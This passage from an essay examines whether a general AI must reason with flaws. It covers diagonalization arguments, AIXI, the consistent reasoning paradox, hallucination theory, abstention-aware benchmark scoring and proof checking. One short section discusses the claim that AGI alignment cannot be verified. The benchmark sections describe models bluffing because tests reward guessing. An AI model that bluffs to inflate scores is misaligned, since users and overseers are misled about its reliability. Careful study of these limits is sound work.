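The result is 1010…, and the predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the pattern is easy to spot. A better predictor might guess 0 twice and then copy the digit two places back. It would get every digit of 1010… right after the first. But for this predictor, the same recipe produces 11001100…, which it gets entirely wrong.

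If the predictor is a program, then "run the predictor and flip its answer" is a program too. The sequence it produces therefore has a computable pattern that the predictor never learns. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because the second program can always choose a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. For example, if the predictor gives 50% every time, the sequence could be 1111…, and the predictor would still give each new 1 a probability of only 50%.

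Carnap replied that some patterns are not worth detecting. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the items at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. His reply is also reasonable for AGI, since none of the definitions in the second section requires a system to learn every computable pattern, and humans don't learn them all either.

Putnam thought scientists escape the argument because they propose theories and use the first one that the data haven't refuted. Sterkenburg points out that this works only for theories that somebody proposes, so the argument also applies to any specific version of the method, as it does to Carnap's rules. If human brains work in a computable way, then for each of us there is a sequence that we would never learn to predict.

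A learner can still do very well against a limited list of rivals, as Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains. Suppose we charge a forecaster 1 bit for giving 50% to the digit that came up, 2 bits for giving it 25%, and so on. One forecaster combines many methods by averaging their forecasts and shifting weight to those that do well. If it gives method $i$ a starting weight of $w_i$, then on any sequence whatsoever

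$$\text{its total charge} \leq \text{method } i\text{'s total charge} - \log_2 w_i.$$

A forecast that combines 1,024 methods of equal weight never falls more than 10 bits behind the best of them, however long the sequence. The combined forecast becomes impossible to compute only when the methods combined must include every computable one.

### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

Shane Legg worked out what breadth costs in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). In Legg's terms, a predictor has learned a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. The complexity $K$ of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it. Flipping a predictor's answers takes only a few extra lines of code, so the sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. It follows that

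$$p \text{ learns every sequence with } K \leq n \ \Rightarrow\ K(p) \geq n - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$. A program of a thousand bits cannot learn every pattern that takes a million bits to describe. It may learn some of them, though. A program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in nothing but zeros, however complicated its beginning.

More encouragingly, Legg also proves that for every $n$ there is a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$, and that its own complexity need not be much greater than $n$. The predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits in parallel and predicts the next digit from one whose output matches the digits so far. Its designer must build in the number of those programs that never stop producing digits. No general method can find this number, because such a method would give us the universal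 predictor that Putnam ruled out.

So for any level of complexity, some computable predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence up to that level, though Legg allows it unlimited time and memory, which real machines lack. This counts against the impossibility version unless "fully general" means learning patterns of every complexity. The predictor does make mistakes at first, but someone who has seen two digits of an unfamiliar sequence and guesses the third wrongly hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

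### AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run

Another response to Putnam is to drop the requirement that a computer can calculate the predictions. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, makes predictions by giving some weight to every computable pattern. AIXI, the top-scoring agent on Legg and Hutter's measure, uses a version of it to learn about its environment.

Even this kind of prediction involves errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite a bound for Solomonoff induction. If a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most

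$$E + O(\sqrt{E}).$$

The number of extra errors grows no faster than the square root of $E$, so when $E$ rises from 100 to 10,000, the limit on them rises about tenfold. Neither the unavoidable errors nor the extra ones come from a reasoning flaw. The informed predictor errs because the outcomes are uncertain, like a person who guesses "one" for the number of heads in two tosses. Solomonoff induction makes extra errors because it also has to learn what kind of coin is being tossed.

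Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI is not *limit-computable* by default, meaning that no program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answer. Hutter's earlier *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had described AIXI as limit-computable, though as a formal definition rather than an algorithm. One reason it is not limit-computable is that AIXI may take either of two equally good actions, but finding out whether they are *exactly* equal can take forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one avoids this problem, and it is limit-computable with a suitable definition of expected reward.

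A limit-computable predictor is still far from usable, because its output never shows whether the current answer is close to the final one, so someone has to decide when to stop it. Sterkenburg notes that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe defeats it. Even the ideal version has an inductive bias, because its starting weights depend on the choice of programming language, and different choices can lead to different predictions.

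AIXI is therefore of limited use to either side. It suggests that generality and flawless reasoning are compatible in principle, but the claim that they can't be combined is about systems that someone could build.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) presents the theorem closest to the claim about AGI, the *consistent reasoning paradox*. The paper concludes that human-like intelligence in AI "necessarily comes with human-like fallibility". Consistent reasoning here means answering correctly when the same problem is worded in different ways. Someone who knows that Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm should say Lisa is taller, whichever of them the question mentions first.

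One of their examples concerns a patient called Jen, who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments and wants to finish as quickly as possible. The first treatment delivers $a_1$ per second and the second delivers $a_2$. If $a_1 = 1/10$ and $a_2 = 1/2$, she should have two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If both rates are $1/2$, she can divide the two seconds between the treatments however she likes.

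The difficulty comes from how the questions may describe numbers. Following a 1936 paper by Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a sentence describe a number by giving a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. Many programs describe $1/2$. If a program has printed 0.5000000 so far, the zeros may continue forever, or a nonzero digit may appear at the billionth place.

A simplified version of Jen's problem shows how the five parts of the paradox work. Let $a_2$ be exactly $1/2$ and $a_1$ be either exactly $1/2$ or very slightly more or less.

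According to **Part I**, an AI can always be right if it only has to handle one sentence for each problem. When the rates differ, it can calculate more digits until the difference appears. When they are equal, this search would never end, but there is only one sentence for that case, so a programmer can store it in advance with a correct answer.

**Part II** is that an AI that accepts every equivalent sentence and always answers must be wrong infinitely often. Suppose someone writes a program for $a_1$ that contains a copy of the AI. The program prints 0.5000… while it runs the AI on this very question, and then continues as follows.

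| AI's answer | How $a_1$ continues | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| At least one second of treatment 1 | Slightly below 1/2 | Treatment 2 only |
| Less than one second of treatment 1 | Slightly above 1/2 | Treatment 1 only |
| No answer | Exactly 1/2 | Any division of two seconds |

Whatever the AI answers, the digits that follow make the answer wrong. A faster computer or more memory doesn't help, and neither does inspecting the program for $a_1$, because that program includes the AI's inspection.

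These failures need not be extremely long. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write down $N$ different questions that the AI gets wrong, each with a length of at most

$$\text{length}(\text{AI}) + \epsilon + \log N,$$

where $\epsilon$ is at most 3,300 characters in the programming language MATLAB. For a trillion questions, $\log N$ adds only 12 characters. The first term can also be smaller than it looks, because only the code that the AI uses for basic arithmetic matters. If that code is a million characters long, there are a trillion failure questions of about 1,003,312 characters or fewer.

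According to **Part III**, checking the answers is harder than producing them. Even a checker that has been given a correct answer may not be able to tell whether the AI is right. Suppose the AI recommends using only treatment 1, and the checker learns that using only treatment 2 is a correct plan. The AI's plan is also correct if the rates are equal, but wrong if $a_2$ is slightly greater, so the checker still has to find out whether the rates are equal.

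Random guessing doesn't get around this. If a randomised checker is right more than half the time on *every* question in some set, then a program without randomness can check the whole set with certainty. Bastounis and colleagues infer that an AGI cannot be "almost sure", and must either know that it is right or do no better than a coin toss. That is true of guarantees that cover every question, including those designed to defeat the checker. It doesn't rule out a checker that is right 95% of the time on the questions people actually ask.

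**Part IV** is that an AI can give a correct answer that nobody can prove correct. Suppose the program for $a_1$ prints zeros after 0.5 while it searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of mathematics, that a particular division of the two seconds is correct. If it finds one, it changes the later digits to make that division wrong. Provided that the axioms don't prove falsehoods, the search never succeeds. The rates are then exactly equal and every division is correct, but none can be proved correct from those axioms.

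Part V lets an AI handle every sentence without ever being wrong by allowing it to answer "I don't know". The user sets a time limit, and the AI compares digits until it finds a difference or runs out of time. With a long enough limit, it will solve any version of the problem in which the rates differ, but it will always give up when they are equal. No program can work out exactly which questions are hopeless without trying them first.

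Bastounis and colleagues stress that much of the paradox is about wording. Computer scientists have known since Turing that no program can correctly answer every question about whether other programs will halt, so any chatbot that always answers such questions must sometimes be wrong. In the paradox, by contrast, each problem is solvable in any one wording, and errors appear only when the AI has to accept all the wordings. An AI also doesn't always need to recognise that two programs describe the same number. For example, if the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times $a_1$, the answer is zero whatever program describes $a_1$.

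These errors are harmless in the simplified example. If $a_1$ is 0.499999 and the AI recommends treatment 1 only, Jen needs about 2.000004 seconds instead of 2. This counts as a failure under the theorem because error is measured by how far the AI's plan is from the best plan, not by how much time Jen loses. An AI that only had to find a plan within a millisecond of the best could stop after a few digits and always be right. The same remedy helped with AIXI's ties. It may not work for every problem the theorem covers, but it shows that some of the forced errors come from requiring more precision than anyone needs.

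### Whether an AGI has to reason consistently

Bastounis and colleagues connect their theorem to AGI in two steps:

$$\text{AGI} \Rightarrow \text{passes the Turing test} \Rightarrow \text{reasons consistently}.$$

The first step is doubtful because most of the definitions in the second section don't require an AGI to pass the Turing test.

The second step has a larger gap. To pass for a human, a machine should behave as a human would. People can tell that two questions about Lisa and John are equivalent, but the theorem's notion of consistent reasoning covers every program that describes a number, including programs a million characters long. Nearly everyone would say "I don't know" when asked about one of those. A machine that imitated them would say the same, which is the way out in Part V, so the Turing test gives it no reason to answer every question. Bastounis and colleagues suggest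 that the interrogator could tell both players to reason consistently, but the human player couldn't do that on questions like these either.

They anticipate part of this objection, which is that an AGI might avoid some of the failure questions by refusing any question longer than a person could read in a lifetime. They reply with the example of asking for the last digit of 00…01. A person with a scrollbar can answer this however many zeros there are, so an AGI that refused long questions would do worse than a human. But the person succeeds by skipping nearly all of the text. An AI with the same scrollbar could do that too, and still decline a long question that requires reading every line.

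Framing effects show that people reason inconsistently even on short questions. If general intelligence required consistent reasoning in the theorem's sense, humans would not have it.

The theorem does support the weaker claim that no computable system can answer every question of this kind, in every wording, without error. Bastounis and colleagues see the ability to say "I don't know" as the human solution too. They conclude that an AGI's ignorance on these questions would have to be real, rather than feigned to seem human.

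### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

"I don't know" does not provide the same escape from a theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, because they allow it from the start. They prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
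- It is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It is *human-level* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The problem they use is to determine whether a program always halts. Let $A$ be an AI system that takes a program and answers "halts", "doesn't halt" or "I don't know". In the simplest case, $A$ isn't random and always finishes. Someone then writes this program, called $G$:

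```
if A(G) = "halts":
    loop forever
otherwise:
    stop
```

If $A$ answers "halts", $G$ loops forever and $A$ is wrong. If $A$ gives any other answer, $G$ halts at once. So if $A$ is accurate, $G$ halts, but $A$ never answers "halts". $A$ has to abstain, because "doesn't halt" would also be false.

The argument above proves only that $G$ halts *if* $A$ is accurate, so a person must know or assume that $A$ is accurate before concluding anything about $G$. A person who trusts $A$ can make that assumption, complete the proof in a few lines, and so solve a problem that $A$ can't. According to the definition, $A$ is then not human-level. If nobody trusted $A$, this proof would give no human an advantage over it.

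This advantage is strange because it doesn't depend on better reasoning. Suppose a friend asks Ann, "Will you answer this question with 'no'?" She can't truthfully answer "yes" or "no", but if she keeps quiet, anyone else in the room can correctly say that she didn't answer "no". The others can do this because the question is about her answer, not theirs.

The same thing would happen to a human whose brain a computer could simulate. Suppose Bob never makes mistakes about programs, and his colleagues know this. If a simulation of Bob replaces $A$ in the program, Bob can't correctly announce that the program halts, but his colleagues can prove that it does. Bob is therefore not a human-level reasoner by this definition, which asks a system to match what *any* human can prove, including humans who have the advantage of not being the subject of the question.

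An AI system in $A$'s position could still understand the argument. The theorem allows it to state that $G$ halts if $A$ is accurate, but not to answer simply "halts" when $G$ queries it. A second AI system that trusted $A$ could give that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether training a new version of $A$ to recognise $G$ would fix the problem. The new version would get $G$ right, but someone could then write a program that recreates the problem by referring to the new version. They also extend the theorem to finite running times. For any time limit $T$, there is a program for which a person who trusts the system can give a short proof of whether it halts within $T$ steps, but the system has to answer "I don't know" unless it runs for nearly $T$ steps itself.

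A further version replaces perfect accuracy with loose calibration. If the system answers "halts" on some fraction of its runs, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 25 percentage points of that fraction. Even with this tolerance, any such system that always finishes will always abstain on some program that halts with a probability of at least 99%.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their theorem is about worst cases, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem also doesn't force the system to make errors, which matters for the claim about AGI. A system can be right every time it answers, and be trusted by everyone who uses it, if it abstains on some questions about itself. It loses the label "human-level" only because, under their definition, a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. The definitions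 in the second section allow much larger gaps.

### Turing on infallible machines

Turing said in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

On its own, this sounds like the impossibility version, but Turing's report from the next year, *Intelligent Machinery* (later edited by Jack Copeland), suggests a narrower reading. Turing was answering people who thought that theorems by Kurt Gödel and others ruled out intelligent machines. He agreed that a machine that must never give a wrong result about the truth of mathematical statements will sometimes be unable to answer. But he replied that never making mistakes "is not a requirement for intelligence". His point was that we shouldn't hold machines to a standard that we don't apply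 to people. An intelligent machine is therefore allowed to make errors but doesn't have to, since it could stay silent instead.

Turing illustrated his reply with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a child. A teacher asks for the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and Gauss immediately writes 483. He has noticed that the numbers go up in equal steps, so he can multiply their average by how many there are:

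$$\frac{15 + 54}{2} \times 14 = 483.$$

Turing then imagines that after several sums of this kind, the teacher sets 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. The numbers would rise in steps of 11 if the ninth were 111, but it is 112. Gauss might miss this and answer 1,887 instead of the correct 1,888. Turing observes that the less intelligent children, who add the numbers one by one, would probably not make this mistake.

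The story illustrates the shared-mechanism version better than the impossibility version. Gauss's eye for patterns produces both his speed and his error, but he could keep the method and check the steps between the numbers before using it. This would take a little longer, but subtracting neighbouring numbers is easier than adding up the whole list, and a machine could check them in no noticeable time.

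### Lucas, Penrose and knowing that one is sound

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue the opposite, that humans can do something no machine can. The theorem applies to any system of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, contains no contradictions, and has proofs that a computer can check. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false, so a system that proves only truths can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

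Lucas argued in 1961 that the human mind is not a computer, because a human can see that the Gödel sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if he is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle. That would rule out AGI under some definitions, with or without reasoning flaws.

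The physicist Roger Penrose gave a later version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes. Suppose some formal system $F$ captures all my powers of reasoning. I know I am sound, meaning I prove only truths, so $F$ is sound. If I add the assumption that I am $F$, the enlarged system $F'$ is sound too, so I know that the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true. But $F'$ can't prove that sentence, so I know something $F'$ can't prove, and the supposition was false.

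The weak point in both arguments is the premise "I know that I am sound". According to Panigrahy and Sharan, a core objection is that people can't be certain of this. A person can prove only that the Gödel sentence is true *if* the system is sound, and a machine can prove that too. The premise even looks false, since people commit fallacies and have no practical way to check all their beliefs for contradictions. If human reasoning contains a contradiction, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it and so doesn't show that there are true sentences people can't prove.

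Penrose's premise, like trust in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, is the assumption that a reasoner makes no mistakes. Both arguments use this assumption to settle a question that the reasoner can't settle. Panigrahy and Sharan make the assumption about another system, which is much easier to defend than making it about oneself. They also don't claim that humans are superior to every machine.

A related question is whether anyone could prove that a general system was free of flaws. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general system infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can correctly determine, for every program,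 whether it behaves that way. The paper also claims that only narrow systems can have safety certificates that remain valid as the systems change themselves.

This limit applies to verifying arbitrary systems and leaves open whether a particular system reasons well. Under Rice's theorem, an engineer can still write one program and prove something about it, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a certificate is possible for a single fixed system at one moment. An AGI could also restrict itself to changes that it can prove harmless, though it would have to pass up some good ones. Legg reaches a similar limit for prediction. Powerful predictors exist beyond a moderate level of complexity, but Gödel's theorem hinders mathematical analysis of them. A system may therefore reason without flaws even though nobody can prove that it does.

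### Which errors the theorems force

These theorems apply to any reasoner that a computer could simulate, and most scientists who hope to build AGI assume that this includes humans. If that assumption is wrong, the theorems might not apply to humans, but then it would also be unclear whether a computer could be an AGI. Either way, the theorems can't show that making an AGI more reliable than humans would deprive it of something humans have.

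As in the first section, the order of "every" and "some" matters. Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor has some sequence that defeats it, but it doesn't produce one sequence that defeats them all. If one predictor fails on 1010…, another can handle it easily. Bastounis and colleagues also say that the questions an AGI fails on will differ from one AGI to another. Part IV of their paradox is an exception, since it provides a fixed list of questions whose answers no AI can prove. But there the AI fails to explain its answers, which may still be correct.

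Forecasting offers the best case that some forced errors are reasoning flaws. In Putnam's construction, the digit 1 can appear every time the forecaster gives it a probability of 50% or less, and never when the forecaster gives it more. Legg credits the statistician Dawid with pointing out that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequence. Systematic miscalibration looks like a flaw by any ordinary standard. But no computable forecaster can avoid it on every sequence, so perhaps the calibration norm should change, as with the norm of complete consistency among millions of beliefs.

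Whatever we call these errors, they have little in common with anchoring, the conjunction fallacy or myside bias. They occur when a system faces a sequence or question that someone has built from the system's own program. Giving an AGI human biases would not protect it from such questions, because the biases would become part of the program and the bound on the length of its failure questions would rise by only a few lines.

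## Removing errors from AI systems by abstention, checking and training

The questions in the last section, which defeat a system by quoting its own program, rarely come up in practice. People who use language models meet more ordinary errors, such as invented birthdays and references to books that don't exist. Developers can teach a model to abstain, check its answers before anyone relies on them, or change how they train it. We can use each method to run the test from the first section, which is to remove a flaw and see whether the other abilities remain.

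### Why language models state falsehoods

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if the training text contained none.

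Their proof links writing statements to judging them. Imagine an exam in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can sit this exam because it gives every statement a probability. Its verdict is "true" if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

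$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{exam}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{exam}}$ is the share of the exam it gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. $\delta$ is small if the model is *calibrated*, which here means that the statements it considers likely make up the same share of its output as of the real text. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models.

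The factor of 2 comes from how the exam weights its statements. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the exam. If the model wrongly classifies one as true, it also writes that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice its share of the exam. The model can also err by giving a true statement too little probability. If it is calibrated, the missing probability can't go to statements it assigns a high probability, so it goes to unlikely ones, almost all of which are false.

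Birthdays are a good example because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. If the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, the model can't tell the true date from the others, so it does badly on that part of the exam and will write false birthdays. Spelling does follow patterns, and models rarely misspell words.

To estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about countries' capitals, which the text mentions many times.

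A base model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has a sensible estimate of a stranger's birthday. The flaw is that it picks a date at random and outputs it as fact. It does this because it has learned to imitate text, and people who write down birthdays usually know them.

Kalai and colleagues therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. That program isn't general, so it doesn't show that the flaw can be separated from generality. But the theorem doesn't show that they are inseparable either, because post-training can produce a model that no longer imitates the statistics of its training text.

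### Scoring rules that make guessing pay

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can raise the score but never lower it, so developers who choose models by their scores end up choosing models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten influential tests. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it less credit than an answer with factual errors.

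The alternative is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability $c$ can expect

$$c - 3(1 - c) = 4c - 3$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only if $c$ is above 75%. At 90% confidence it gains 0.6 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, because the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

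They compared two older OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini with an instruction to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini, but when the question said that only right answers would earn credit, it got slightly more right than o4-mini did under the same instruction (20.2%). Its caution had made it withhold some answers it could have got right. That caution also prevented nearly ten wrong answers for every right one lost. This is good evidence that a developer can remove much of a model's tendency to bluff without removing its ability to answer correctly, although more than half of the answers that GPT-5-mini still gave were wrong.

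Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four stronger models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the models chose the better of their two answers instead of declining.)

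With the penalty stated but no remedy applied, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Accuracy and abstention in late 2026

Newer models are much better at this. AA-Omniscience is a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, scored as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a new version without the questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

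The table combines that result with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two columns and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are approximate because they were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer or a partial one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4% | 38% |
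| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Which model is best depends on the price of an error. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, Fable leads easily. If it costs 3, Fable, Carbon and Argon are nearly level, with between 42 and 46 points. If it costs 9, Argon leads with about 30 and Fable falls below zero. (Fable might decline more often if it knew about the higher penalty, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment generally did.)

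The three models that score about the same with a penalty of 3 suggest a trade-off, since the ones that make fewer errors also give fewer right answers. But the trade-off isn't fixed, because Fable gives more right answers than Opus and fewer wrong ones. Accuracy alone can also mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right and Argon 50%, but their net scores were 43 and 42 because Argon gave far fewer wrong answers.

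Rankings are beginning to reflect this. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its main index on the accuracy score and another 5% on not hallucinating.

Neither abstention nor more knowledge helps when a model usually knows the answer but sometimes gets it wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%.

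### Validity against breadth

Other researchers have studied whether a generator can avoid falsehoods and still be able to say everything that is true. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2024) treats learning to generate as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language, defined as an infinite set of valid strings, from an infinite list of candidates. The opponent then reveals the valid strings one by one, eventually revealing all of them. After each string, the generator has to produce a new one. It wins if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid.

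Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some generator can win this game for any such list. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that, for many lists, no learner can eventually identify the language the opponent chose. A generator can therefore learn to produce correct output without identifying exactly which outputs are correct. It does so by keeping to safe outputs, which may leave out much of the language.

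For example, suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and the generator has seen every number up to a million except 7. Perhaps 7 is the exception, or perhaps the opponent hasn't presented it yet. The generator therefore risks either producing an invalid string by including 7 or omitting a valid one by excluding it.

One sensible policy is to avoid the smallest number that hasn't appeared and allow all the others. If 7 is the exception, this policy eventually settles on exactly the right set. If there is no exception, 7 will eventually appear, and the generator will then avoid another number. It always leaves out one valid number, so it never covers the whole set.

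Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that this problem is common. For every list of languages on which Gold's task is impossible, no generator of a broad type that includes next-word predictors can eventually both avoid invalid strings and cover the whole language. They later proved the same for generators of any type.

This is probably the closest AI theory has come to proving that a system with breadth must make errors. However, breadth here means being able to produce *every* valid string, which is much more than handling every kind of task. A novelist who could write any English sentence except one would not have a narrower mind than other novelists. In the number example, a generator can avoid errors by giving up one number at a time. For some lists it must give up more, but the theorem doesn't imply that any task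 requires the missing strings.

The result also depends on the generator seeing only valid strings. If the opponent also shows it invalid strings, labeled as invalid, the generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every list of this kind. In the example, the generator can assume that all numbers are valid until the opponent labels 7 as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training helps for this reason, since a rater who marks an answer as wrong supplies a negative example. But real raters mark only the errors they notice, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the learning takes.

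### Proof checking

A checker can stop errors from reaching anyone even if the generator keeps making them, and in mathematics it can do so with complete reliability. Lean, for example, is a computer language for writing proofs, with a program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or how.

Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports an example that concerns the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations, and no fewer. Decades of earlier work had brought the exponent down from 3, for the method taught in schools, to about 2.37. For $n = 1{,}000$, the school method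 takes a billion operations, compared with

$$1000^{2.25} \approx 5.6 \text{ million},$$

if we ignore constant factors. According to Maier, OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again for themselves. The November paper added the proof that nothing faster exists, with the exponent formalized in Lean. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, but a proof checker takes no account of what anyone expects.

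The checker has to be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a bad proof. If a generator produces a correct proof in 1 attempt out of 100, then 500 attempts with a sound checker give a 99.3% chance of at least one correct proof and no chance of accepting a wrong one. With the same generator, a reviewer who accepts every good proof but also 1 in 100 bad ones would accept about 100 good proofs and 99 bad ones in every 10,000 attempts. About half the proofs accepted by this 99% reliable reviewer would be wrong.

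This works because a formal proof contains everything the checker needs. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but each step is easy to check. The consistent reasoning paradox includes answers that are harder to check than to produce, but those answers don't come with proofs. Experts used to take a long time to write a long proof in a form that a checker accepts, but that is changing quickly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

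The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. Suppose a programmer asks for a list-sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. So a person still has to read the statement and its definitions, though not the proof.

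Most questions have no formal statement of this kind. A checker can confirm that the budget for a hospital adds up, but it can't prove from axioms that the builders will finish on time. An AI also has to use the checkers that are available. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to write an app for practising simple chess endgames. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, but they often included positions that break the rules of chess. One app had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the mistake, but the model didn't use it.

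### Whether a system with errors inside can be flawless

When a generator is paired with a sound checker, the checker rejects the generator's many errors before the system delivers an answer. Whether the system counts as flawless depends on whether we take its conclusions to include the rejected answers or only the delivered ones.

A program looking for a factor of 91 might try 2, 3 and 5 before it gets to 7. Trying 5 is not an error, because the program never concludes that 5 divides 91. Likewise, a mathematician who has ten bad ideas before a good one may be reasoning well. If the combined system treats each attempted proof as only a candidate until it passes the check, then it has no disposition to reach false conclusions in mathematics, and so lacks that flaw by the definition in the first section.

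The generator itself still has the flaw, and would show it if someone disconnected the checker. The flaw can also limit what the combined system can prove. If the generator tends to overlook some kind of construction, the system will fail to find proofs that need it, and will waste computation on failed attempts.

Checking matters for the shared-mechanism version of the claim about AGI. Suppose that the same loose leaps in reasoning produce a generator's false proofs and its most original true ones. Training it not to make those leaps might then prevent some discoveries, and the flaw would be inseparable from the ability in the generator. But adding a checker to reject the false proofs would give the whole system the discoveries without the false conclusions. So even if errors and abilities are inseparable in one part of a mind, they may be separable in the mind as a whole.

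However, the argument applies only to questions that a sound checker can settle. For other questions, the system has to rely on weaker checks, such as comparing two of its own answers, and some errors will get through.

### Image features that both inform and mislead

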